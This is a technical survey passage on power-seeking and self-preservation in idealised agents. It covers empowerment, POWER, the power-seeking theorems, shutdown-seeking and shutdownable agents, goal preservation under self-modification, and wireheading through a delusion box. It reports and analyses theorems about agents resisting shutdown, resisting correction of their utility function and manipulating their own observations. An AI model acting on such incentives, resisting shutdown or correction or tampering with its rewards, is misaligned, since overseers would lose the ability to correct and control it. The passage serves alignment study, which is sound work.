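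Abel and colleagues also define plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. Over the same pair of windows, the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity has a limit that depends on the lengths of the windows and the numbers of possible actions and observations, so the agent cannot maximize both at once.

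They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. A mouse that maximised empowerment would go to the room with the working lever, where it would learn least from watching the light. If ability includes being able to respond to new information, then more empowerment doesn't always mean more ability.

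### POWER, or average attainable value

Another approach is to measure how well an agent could do at many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A goal is a reward function R, which gives a reward for being in each state. Let V*(s) be the highest total discounted reward that the agent could expect from state s onwards, under reward function R. Turner and colleagues define

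POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over some probability distribution D of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

Suppose the breakable robot runs forever and has three states: it has just worked, it has just rested, or it is broken. Let D draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An intact robot can move to the best of the three states and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three random rewards, which is 3/4. A broken robot stays broken, so its POWER is the average of a single random reward, which is 1/2.

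These numbers depend on D. If D contained only a reward function that gave 1 for being broken and 0 otherwise, the intact and broken robots would both have a POWER of 1, because the intact robot could break itself at the next step. The numbers also depend on whether the damage is permanent. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a robot that could repair itself in one step would lose at most 0.01 of POWER by breaking.

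Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for depending on an arbitrary number of steps. In one example, a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the number grows. They also show that when empowerment counts only the final state, it can leave out control over what happens along the way.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which empowerment differs greatly from the ability to reach goals. A person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. A robot assistant controls which of the person's actions have any effect. If the robot enables a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, the person's empowerment is 9 bits, but they can't reach any of the goals. If it enables the actions that lead to the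 goals, the person can reach every goal, but their empowerment is only about 3.7 bits.

The two kinds of measure also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The setting favoured agreement, because every possible outcome was one of the goals. An agent could therefore maximise one kind of ability without maximising the other.

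POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that one policy in a lottery is to choose the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the best policy for each reward function with the one the agent would actually come up with. An agent that damaged its own ability to plan would lose this second kind of POWER even if its body could still do everything it could before.

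### The case for the thesis

The best argument for the ability thesis starts from Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, the value of s to an optimal agent is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

In this equation, a state's value depends only on what can follow from it, not on the past. For the robot that earns 1 for each step of WORK, the value is the number of steps left if the robot is intact and 0 if it is broken. An agent that compares states by this value appears to be comparing its own future abilities.

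It follows that extra options cannot hurt an optimal agent. If an agent can do everything in one state that it could do in another, with the same rewards, the first state is worth at least as much to it, whatever its goal. Salge and colleagues make a similar point informally by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, and most would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned.

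The argument is stronger for an agent that does not yet know its goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that acts for a while before it learns which reward function to optimise. Until then, the agent should weigh the average reward it collects against the POWER it ends up with. If every state has the same average reward, it should maximise POWER.

But Bellman's equation shows only that value depends on *what* can follow, whereas the ability thesis requires it to depend on *how much* can follow. Two states may offer the same number of options even if only one state's options help the agent achieve its goal. The equation also includes the immediate reward. At the first step, WORK and REST both leave the robot with 7 open sequences and a future value of 2, but WORK earns 1 immediately and REST earns nothing. An increasing function of ability correctly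 predicts that this robot will not break itself at either of the first two steps, but it cannot predict that the robot will work.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, optimal policies tend to keep options open. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that rewards depend only on the state. They define "tend to" by comparing two actions across every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other is, whichever reward function they start with.

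Suppose the robot's three states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. There are six possible orders, and the broken state has the highest reward in two of them. So an optimal robot that runs forever should break itself in those two cases and stay intact in the other four.

The general theorems rely on symmetries of this kind. According to one of them, if the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, the first action tends to be optimal. A copy is the same pattern of options with the names of some states swapped. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states on either side only by choosing between these two actions now.

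Another theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. So if the agent could stay forever in any of at least three states, most shuffled reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than any particular one of them. If one of these states represents being destroyed or shut down, the agent can never leave it, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player who dies is stuck on a single final screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few resemble the game's score.

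The theorems support the increasing version less than they might seem to, because they are about how many reward functions favour an action, while the ability thesis is about what every agent does. The robot that should break itself in two cases out of six is consistent with the theorems but is a counterexample to the thesis.

The counts also treat every shuffled reward function as equally important. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to choose a good reward function. And the counts depend on what we take the outcomes to be. Suppose we assign random utilities to the breakable robot's possible outcomes and ask how often BREAK is an optimal first move:

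| What we assign random utilities to | How often BREAK is an optimal first move |
|---|---|
| The robot's final condition, intact or broken | 1 in 2 |
| The three states of the robot that runs forever | 1 in 3 |
| The fifteen histories of the three-step robot | 1 in 15 |

So we can't say how unusual it is for self-damage to be optimal until we have decided what the agent's utility can depend on.

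An action that is optimal for most reward functions may not lead to the most POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but the route with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. The route with more POWER keeps an extra destination available, but it is a detour for an agent that wants to go somewhere else. An agent that maximised POWER would take the detour every time.

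Real agents also do not meet the theorems' assumptions. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks involve incomplete information. They expect their main conclusions to hold in such cases, but they do not claim to have proved that real agents will seek power. The theorems also do not cover damage to the machinery that computes an embedded agent's policy, because they treat destruction as a state of the environment that an optimal policy can foresee and avoid.

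### The ability to reach one's own goal

The own-goal version avoids these objections because it makes no claim about goals in general. Suppose an agent cares only about the probability of reaching some goal condition. Its ability to reach the goal from a given state is the highest probability of success it could achieve from there. By Bellman's equation, an optimal agent always chooses an action that keeps this probability as high as possible. The same argument works when rewards arrive at every step, if the state includes the rewards already collected. Every optimal agent, including one that destroys itself, therefore satisfies the own-goal version.

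Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind, which Heitzig and Potham introduced. The ability to reach a goal is 1 in any state where the goal holds. It is 0 in a final state where the goal does not hold. In every other state it is

C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)]

where the average is over the states that may follow if the agent pursues the goal. If the robot's goal is to be broken and γ is 0.9, its ability to reach this goal is 0.9 while it is intact and about to break itself, and 1 once it is broken. So BREAK raises its ability. If its goal is to have worked at least once, BREAK as a first move lowers its ability from 0.9 to 0.

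An observer has to know the robot's goal already to tell which of these two results applies. But the ability thesis was supposed to predict an agent's behavior without knowledge of its goal. The observer also learns little from finding that the own-goal version fits an agent. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is optimal for some combination of belief and goal, so the own-goal version fits any such policy if both are chosen suitably.

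POWER connects the own-goal version to the increasing version. If the distribution D covers many reward functions, an observer can calculate POWER without knowing what the agent wants, but an agent with an unusual goal may not maximise it. If D contains only the agent's own reward function, POWER is a rescaled measure of how much of that reward the agent can still obtain. This makes the observer's predictions more accurate, but only because the observer has put the agent's goal into D.

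## Agents that reduce their own abilities on purpose

Suppose someone offers the breakable robot 10 for breaking itself, and the offer stands at all three steps. Each step of WORK still earns 1. The robot does best by working twice and then breaking itself, which earns 12. Breaking itself at the second step would earn 11, and breaking itself at the first step would earn 10.

The increasing version of the ability thesis, on which more ability is always better, is consistent with this, because the robot loses no open sequences by breaking at the last step.

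If the offer lapses after the first step, breaking at once earns 10 and any other first move earns at most 3, so the robot should break itself immediately. BREAK leaves it with 1 open sequence, whereas WORK would have left it with 7. Staying intact scores higher under every strictly increasing f, so the increasing version is false of this robot.

A defender can't count the 10 as a kind of ability, because the broken robot can only rest and has nothing to spend its earnings on. Money often is a kind of ability in other cases, since a person who sells a tool may be able to do more afterwards.

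A utility function over histories can describe the robot's choice, and it need not be the trivial one. A function equal to total earnings fits the choice and also predicts what the robot would do at other prices. If the offer were 2 instead of 10, the robot should turn it down and work throughout for 3.

The unrestricted version, in which f can decrease as well as increase, can account for the lapsing offer, because any decreasing f makes breaking immediately the best choice. But the same f also implies that the robot would accept an offer of 2.

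### The lamp

A lamp next to the robot turns red or green before the first step. The color has no effect on what the robot can do. When the lamp is red, the robot breaks itself at once, and when it is green, the robot works for all three steps.

Suppose the robot's first move maximises some function f of the number of sequences left open after that move. The robot chooses BREAK when the lamp is red, so f(1) must be at least f(7). It chooses WORK when the lamp is green, so f(7) must be at least f(1). Therefore f(1) = f(7), which means the two moves score the same under both colours and f explains neither choice.

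Adding up f over all three steps allows slightly more functions. Breaking at once and working throughout must then have the same total, so 3f(1) = f(7) + f(3) + f(1). A non-constant f can satisfy this. For example, f(7) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(3) = 2 gives both courses a total of 3. But an observer who knew this function still couldn't tell which of the two the robot would choose. If the robot runs forever and we always count three steps ahead, f has only two values, and they must be equal, so f is constant, which the unrestricted version rules out.

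The argument doesn't depend on counting sequences. It works for any measure of ability that the colour of the lamp leaves unchanged.

Such a robot could be quite ordinary. For example, the lamp might show whether the offer of 10 is open, in which case total earnings explain both choices.

A defender of the thesis may reply that the lamp belongs in the description of the robot's abilities. This is reasonable if the lamp's colour carries information about those abilities. If a red lamp meant that the robot's battery was about to fail, WORK would leave it with fewer than 7 sequences, and a function of ability could take that into account. But in the example, the robot has the same options under both colours.

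The defender could instead treat being broken after a red lamp and being broken after a green lamp as different conditions with different values of f. That would fit the robot's behavior, but f would no longer depend only on how much the robot can do. It would be like letting the utility of money depend on the day of the week to fit the Allais choices.

A more principled way to include the lamp is to replace the number of open sequences with the set of histories still possible. This set differs between red and green because every history in it begins with the lamp's colour. But at the end of the run, the set contains only the history that happened, so a function of the set can be any utility function over histories. The thesis would then fit every deterministic policy, for the same reason that the trivial utility function does.

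### Stopping when the task is done

Ordinary programs often behave like the robot with the lamp. A program that sorts a list outputs the result and exits, after which it can do nothing more. It exits earlier if the list is short. When it finishes a short list, it could still carry out as many further instructions as it could at the same moment with a long list half sorted. Whether the task is finished plays the role of the lamp.

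The breakable robot gives a numerical example of the problem. In the previous section, a function with f(7) = 2, f(1) = 1 and f(3) = 0 fitted a robot that works for one step and then breaks itself. Suppose the robot sometimes gets a job that takes one step and sometimes a job that takes two, and breaks itself at the step after it finishes. Its total is f(7) + 2f(1) with the short job and f(7) + f(3) + f(1) with the long one. Both must be the highest available, so f(3) = f(1), and the total is the same whether the robot breaks itself or keeps working at the second step. A utility function that rewards finishing the job and subtracts a little for each step spent intact explains both cases.

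Whether a program damages itself by exiting depends on whether we take the agent to be the running process or the stored file. After exiting, the process can do nothing more. The file is unchanged, and someone can run the program again.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) contrasts agents that seek to shut down immediately with agents that eventually shut down. The first kind is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its work. A utility function that decreases with ability describes this kind, but not an agent that stays on for exactly as long as its task requires.

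### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies agents that may seek their own death because of how their rewards are set. It starts from AIXI, an ideal learner that considers every computable environment. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

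Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If no observation arrives, the agent's policy has nothing to respond to, so the agent never acts again.

They compare this with a second definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. They prove that every policy has the same value under both definitions if that reward is 0, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the agent's expected total. An agent can therefore behave as if death were worth 0 even though its designer never specified that value.

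Whether an agent chooses to die can depend on the sign of its rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value is not 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

Shifting an agent's rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 changes its behavior because the implicit reward for death stays at 0, which was the worst reward and is now the best. This is consistent with the rule that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing, since the constant isn't added to the reward for death. If the designer included an explicit death state and shifted its reward along with the others, the agent would behave as before.

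The breakable robot shows the difference. The table starts from its original earnings, with no offer for BREAK.

| Actions | Original total | Subtract 2 from steps begun intact | Subtract 2 from every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK, WORK, WORK | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| WORK, WORK, BREAK | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| WORK, BREAK, REST | 1 | −3 | −5 |
| BREAK, REST, REST | 0 | −2 | −6 |

Subtracting 2 from every step lowers all the totals by 6 and leaves their order unchanged. If we instead subtract 2 only from steps that the robot begins intact and leave steps it begins broken at 0, breaking first gives a total of −2, which is higher than the −3 from working throughout.

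Negative rewards alone do not make breaking first the best choice for this robot. If we subtract 1.2 from each reward instead of 2, each step of WORK gives −0.2, so working throughout gives −0.6, while breaking first gives −1.2. The robot receives a negative reward for the step at which it breaks itself, whereas the agent in the theorem receives no reward for its last action. Breaking first becomes the robot's best choice only when we subtract more than 1.5.

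Each action leaves the same abilities in all three columns. An observer could fit an increasing f to the original robot and a decreasing f to the one that breaks itself, but would need to know the rewards or watch the robot to decide which to use.

It is also debatable whether the missing probability represents death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. They argue that treating it as ignorance is just as natural, because a program that stops making predictions may be a poor model of a world that carries on.

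In one example, action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 has a 1/2 chance of earning 2 and a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Under the death interpretation, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the safe action is better.

Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent needs a rule for outcomes it can't assign probabilities to. One rule Wyeth and Hutter study is to assume the worst continuation. In this example the lowest possible reward is 1, so a pessimistic agent assumes that it will receive 1 forever. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the risky action is better. Under this rule, adding the same amount to every reward no longer changes the agent's behaviour, because the worst reward shifts with the others. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism,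 and they leave open which rule is right.

### Agents designed to seek their own end

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a suicidal agent could act as its own safety device, since it would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough. They add that such an agent would be dangerous in other ways and that giving it a safe means of self-destruction is a significant design challenge.

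In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing something useful. If it can't shut itself down, its best option is to pursue the secondary goal. Alternatively, its designers could give it only the goal of being shut down and promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. The AI would then work well so that its designers would shut it down, which would end its ability to work.

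Even an agent of this kind may want more ability for a while. Conitzer warns that such an agent might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it had really been shut down. In terms of the ability thesis, an agent whose goal is to end with no abilities could spend most of its existence acquiring them.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a related result for agents that need not maximise expected utility. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed will try to get it pressed, and one that prefers it not to be pressed will try to prevent that. One of the conditions is that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available. Thornley also proves that patient agents will accept losses early on to influence whether someone presses the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger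 losses.

Training may also produce the opposite of what the designer intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. Some steps are useful because they lead towards shutdown, but an agent that treats that usefulness as a reward may stay on to keep taking them. An observer could then wrongly conclude that the agent wants to preserve itself.

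### Gaining by giving up options

An agent can also do better by removing its own options when someone else is watching. Suppose a robot is using a charging station and a rival is deciding whether to come in. If the rival comes in, the robot can give way or fight.

| What happens | Robot's utility | Rival's utility |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays away | 4 | 1 |
| The rival comes in and the robot gives way | 1 | 2 |
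| The rival comes in and the robot fights | 0 | 0 |

Once the rival is inside, the robot does better by giving way. The rival can work this out, so it comes in, and the robot gets 1. But suppose the robot first disables its reverse gear, in full view of the rival, and so can no longer give way. The rival would now get 0 by coming in, so it stays away and the robot gets 4.

The previous section's claim that extra options cannot hurt an optimal agent assumed that the rewards and the environment's responses would stay the same. That assumption fails here because the rival responds to what the robot could do, as well as to what it does. An embedded agent is especially open to such responses because others may be able to inspect its machinery.

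The robot gains from disabling its reverse gear only if the rival notices. If it does so in secret, the rival comes in anyway and the robot has to fight, which earns it 0.

If the robot has its reverse gear, it can choose between two outcomes once the rival has come in, which is 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot doesn't have the gear, the rival stays away and the robot has no choice left to make, so its empowerment is 0.

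A defender of the thesis might say that the robot has gained a more important ability, which is to keep the rival out. This is the own-goal version of the thesis. It fits the robot, but only an observer who knows the utilities in the table can apply it, because the robot would have done better to keep its reverse gear if it had preferred the rival to enter.

### Agents with no preference about how long they last

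A utility function over histories fits all of these agents. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) discusses agents that are harder to describe this way. They have preferences between many possible lives, or trajectories, of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose an agent cares about paperclips and faces three trajectories:

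- X lasts one step and produces 5 paperclips.
- Y lasts two steps and produces 3 paperclips.
- Y⁺ lasts two steps and produces 4 paperclips.

The agent always chooses Y⁺ over Y, but chooses at random between X and Y and between X and Y⁺. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, X would have the same utility as both Y and Y⁺, which is impossible if Y⁺ has more utility than Y. The agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of Completeness because it neither prefers one of X and Y to the other nor ranks them as equally good. A constant utility function would still make all its choices optimal, but it would not explain why the agent always chooses Y⁺ over Y.

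Thornley aims to design useful agents that don't resist shutdown. He argues that a competent agent will never be certain how long it will last, so its real choices are between lotteries that give some probability to each possible length. He then adds a further condition, that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. He proves that, under this condition, the agent won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another.

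In one of his examples, an agent that cares about paperclips can allow its shutdown or resist it:

| Choice | Paperclips if it lasts one step | Paperclips if it lasts two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist the shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, because that gives it one more paperclip whatever the actual length turns out to be.

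The same indifference can make the agent reckless. In another example, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it stays in operation, which has a probability of 0.99 if it works legally and 0.01 if it steals. Thornley's agent steals, although this reduces its expected total from $100 to $3. It isn't trying to get shut down, since it would also steal if stealing made shutdown less likely. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

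These agents can still take care to avoid damage, because Thornley counts only a specific signal as shutdown. He imagines a robot that collects rubbish and is certain to receive the signal at the fifth step. It can cross a busy road now, with a 50% chance of being incapacitated, or wait one step until the road is clear. The expected utility is 2 for crossing and 3 for waiting, so it waits. A wrecked robot and a shut-down robot can both do nothing, so no function of ability alone can distinguish them. But this robot will give something up to avoid being wrecked and won't do so to avoid being shut down.

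Some evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of behaviour. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents and language models to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. They then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. According to a summary of the paper, the Qwen model did so with an average probability of 0.62 before training and 0.30 after it, while for Llama the figure fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

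Thornley shows that, under further conditions, such an agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it will last. An observer can give it a separate utility function for each length and add up the expected utilities, ignoring how likely each length is. This describes the agent's choices between lotteries that share the same possible lengths. However, the agent does not maximise the expected value of a single utility function over trajectories, because it also violates Independence.

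Thornley proves this with three lotteries. X and Y each either end after one step with a payoff of 1 or last for two steps, in which case the total payoff is 6 for X and 5 for Y. The agent therefore prefers X. But X has a 0.2 chance of lasting for two steps, while Y has a 0.8 chance. When each is mixed half and half with Z, which always lasts for two steps and has a payoff of 1, the average payoff among the two-step cases is about 1.83 for the mixture with X and 2.78 for the mixture with Y. The mixture with Y has the higher average because Y lasts for two steps more often, so its payoff of 5 gets more weight relative to Z's payoff of 1. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y.

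This gives the agent a reason to arrange in advance to shut down immediately after bad news, which removes bad cases from the averages for longer lives. Thornley expects that agents able to do this with few drawbacks would often arrange to shut down after all but the very best news. They would be giving up their future abilities on purpose, even though they have no preference for a shorter life. He also considers whether such an agent might change its preferences to avoid violating Independence, but he expects this to be difficult and to have significant drawbacks.

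## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its utility function

An agent that can rewrite its own program can also rewrite its built-in utility function. Its body would keep the same abilities, but the agent might use them for something quite different. Several writers have argued that a capable agent would refuse to make such a change. If they are right, an observer can usually attribute the same utility function to the agent throughout its life. If they are wrong, the observer needs a new function after each change, or a more complicated one that covers the agent's whole history.

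### The goal-preservation argument

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a version of the argument into a design for a self-rewriting program. The program starts with a utility function, axioms about its own hardware and code, and a routine that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

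The design doesn't protect the machine's abilities in the same way. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the machine's rewrites can be optimal even when they destroy the proof searcher. For example, a machine might delete the searcher after proving that any further search would lower its expected utility. It would then have lost its ability to improve itself, and that loss would be optimal by its own utility function.

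Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that the same tendency will appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless something counteracts it. His argument can be set out as five premises:

- The agent has a utility function and chooses its actions by it.
- It judges a proposed change to that function by the function it has now.
- It can foresee how the change would alter its later actions.
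- The altered actions would score lower on the present function.
- Nothing else about the change makes up for this loss.

Omohundro supports the first premise by arguing that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that we also want to play checkers. Before each action, the program must decide which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides.

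*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) contains an example that illustrates the next three premises. An agent that wants to produce paperclips considers changing its goal to producing thumbtacks. It still wants paperclips when it makes this choice, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will probably keep the old one.

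The last premise is the least secure. Omohundro claims only that almost all systems will protect their utility functions, and Miller and colleagues list his three exceptions. An agent may change its utility function because it values having one of a particular form, because it needs the resources used to store it, or because the change would lead other agents to treat it better.

### Hibbard's proof

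Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a formal version of the argument. In his model, a policy returns two things after every history: an action, and the policy that will choose the next action. A policy can name itself as its successor, in which case nothing changes. The value of a policy π after history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where a′ is the action that π picks, π′ is the successor that it picks, and the last term is an average over what the agent might observe next. The function u is the same at every step, so the agent judges its successors by its present utility function. Let π* be the policy that always picks the action and successor with the highest value. Hibbard proves that π* always picks itself as its successor.

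The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π* could do strictly better by handing over to another policy. Then the other policy must have a higher value than π* after some observation. But at that point π* would pick the best combination of action and successor from all those available, which include any that the other policy could pick, so the other policy can't have a higher value.

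Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The last assumption matters because several successors may be equally good. The proof shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but others might. Hibbard also warns that a real agent may make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

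### Three ways to evaluate a change

Everitt and colleagues study two kinds of self-modification. In their model of policy modification, each action has the two parts described earlier, and the second part selects the next policy. The agent can't choose from all possible policies, because a policy must respond to every history and histories include past choices of policy, so there are always more possible policies than choices. The agent therefore chooses from a set of named policies, such as all computer programs.

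In the model of utility modification, the second part of the action chooses the agent's next utility function, and the agent's next action is optimal for that function. This model allows just as many changes in behaviour, because every deterministic policy is optimal for its trivial utility function. Both models exaggerate what real agents can do, since they let the agent make any of these changes at any time.

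An agent that plans ahead in these models needs to settle which utility function it will score the future by, and which policy it expects to choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Utility function that scores each later step | Policy that the agent expects to follow later | Attitude to modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Favours it |
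| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose the breakable robot, which earns 1 for each step of WORK, has three steps in total and can rewrite its utility function. The new function awards 10 for each later step of rest and nothing for work, so the robot will rest once it has this function. The rewrite might take up the whole first step, or the robot might be able to work during that step too, as the two-part actions of Everitt and colleagues allow.

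| Evaluation | Rewriting takes the first step | Rewriting while working at the first step | Never rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Ignorant | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The hedonistic robot values each of the two steps of rest at 10, so it rewrites its utility function. The realistic robot foresees that it will rest after the rewrite, but it scores that rest at 0 because it still judges by earnings. The ignorant robot wrongly expects to keep working after the rewrite, so it expects to lose only the step it spends rewriting, or nothing if it can work and rewrite at the same time.

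The hedonistic robot's comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the new function gave 1 for each step of rest instead of 10, the robot would behave the same way after rewriting, but the total would be 2 instead of 20, so the hedonistic robot would keep working. The realistic robot's figures would not change, because it uses the new function only to predict its later behaviour.

For the realistic robot, spending the first step on the rewrite is as bad as choosing BREAK, since both are worth 0. But the rewrite leaves its motor intact, so it could still physically do anything it could have done after a step of WORK. So if we measure ability by what the robot's body can do, the increasing version of the ability thesis, on which more ability is always better, can't explain why the robot refuses the rewrite.

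### What Everitt and colleagues proved

Their Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that gives 1 to everything. In their model, the utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so no agent's total can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A hedonistic agent that makes this switch reaches that total whatever it does in the world.

One example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. If a bug in the interface lets the program set its own utility to 1, a hedonistic program will do so. It may then have no preferences about anything, including whether it is shut down, or it may act only to survive and keep its new utility function.

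Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent values two policies equally if they take the same actions in the world, even if they make different modifications. The agent may therefore modify itself or not. It could even damage its own circuitry, because it doesn't consider how the damage would affect its later actions.

Theorem 16 concerns realistic agents. Suppose the agent's initial policy, π₁, is optimal under the realistic evaluation, and π_t is whatever policy the agent has given itself by step t. Then, for any sequence of observations,

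Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where h is the history that results and Q₁ is the realistic value of an action by the original utility function. However often the agent has modified itself, its next action is as good by its original standard as the one its original policy would have taken.

The proof is by induction. The initial policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally, and consider a successor that would choose suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy would have as successor, and the current policy would not pick it. The next policy therefore also chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to every later policy.

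This result is stronger than Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy and does not need a rule for breaking ties. But it guarantees good actions only in histories that the agent can reach, so a later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that the agent's choices rule out.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent keeps the same utility function. The robot could double all its utilities, or replace total earnings with a trivial function that rewards exactly what it was already going to do. Neither change would alter its behaviour, so both are harmless under the realistic evaluation. Some changes may even be useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster.

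The result rests on several assumptions:

- The agent knows which of its actions modify it and predicts how each modification would change its later actions.
- Its utility function does not reward or punish modifications as such.
- Its beliefs about the next observation depend on its actions in the world but not on its modifications.
- It starts with a policy that is exactly optimal, so the guarantee does not extend to agents with bounded rationality.
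- Only the agent modifies itself. Nobody else does.

It can be a problem if a realistic agent keeps its first utility function. If its designers chose the wrong function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the function to change as the agent learned more about what they valued, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

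*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent tends to preserve its goals. It argues that abandoning a goal doesn't amount to neglecting a necessary means to any goal the agent has. For instance, once the robot stops valuing earnings, resting no longer conflicts with its goal.

This may be a good objection to calling the change irrational, but it doesn't affect Theorem 16. The realistic robot compares 0 with 3 *before* the rewrite, while it still values earnings, so it never makes the change. The objection does show how much the argument relies on the agent weighing the later consequences of its choice. A robot that cared only about its earnings at the current step would have no reason to turn down a rewrite it could make while working.

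### The delusion box

An agent can also defeat the purpose of its utility function without changing it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent gives the box a program that it uses to alter the agent's next observation. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of idealised learning agent, all modelled on AIXI and differing mainly in their utility functions.

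| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal met, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
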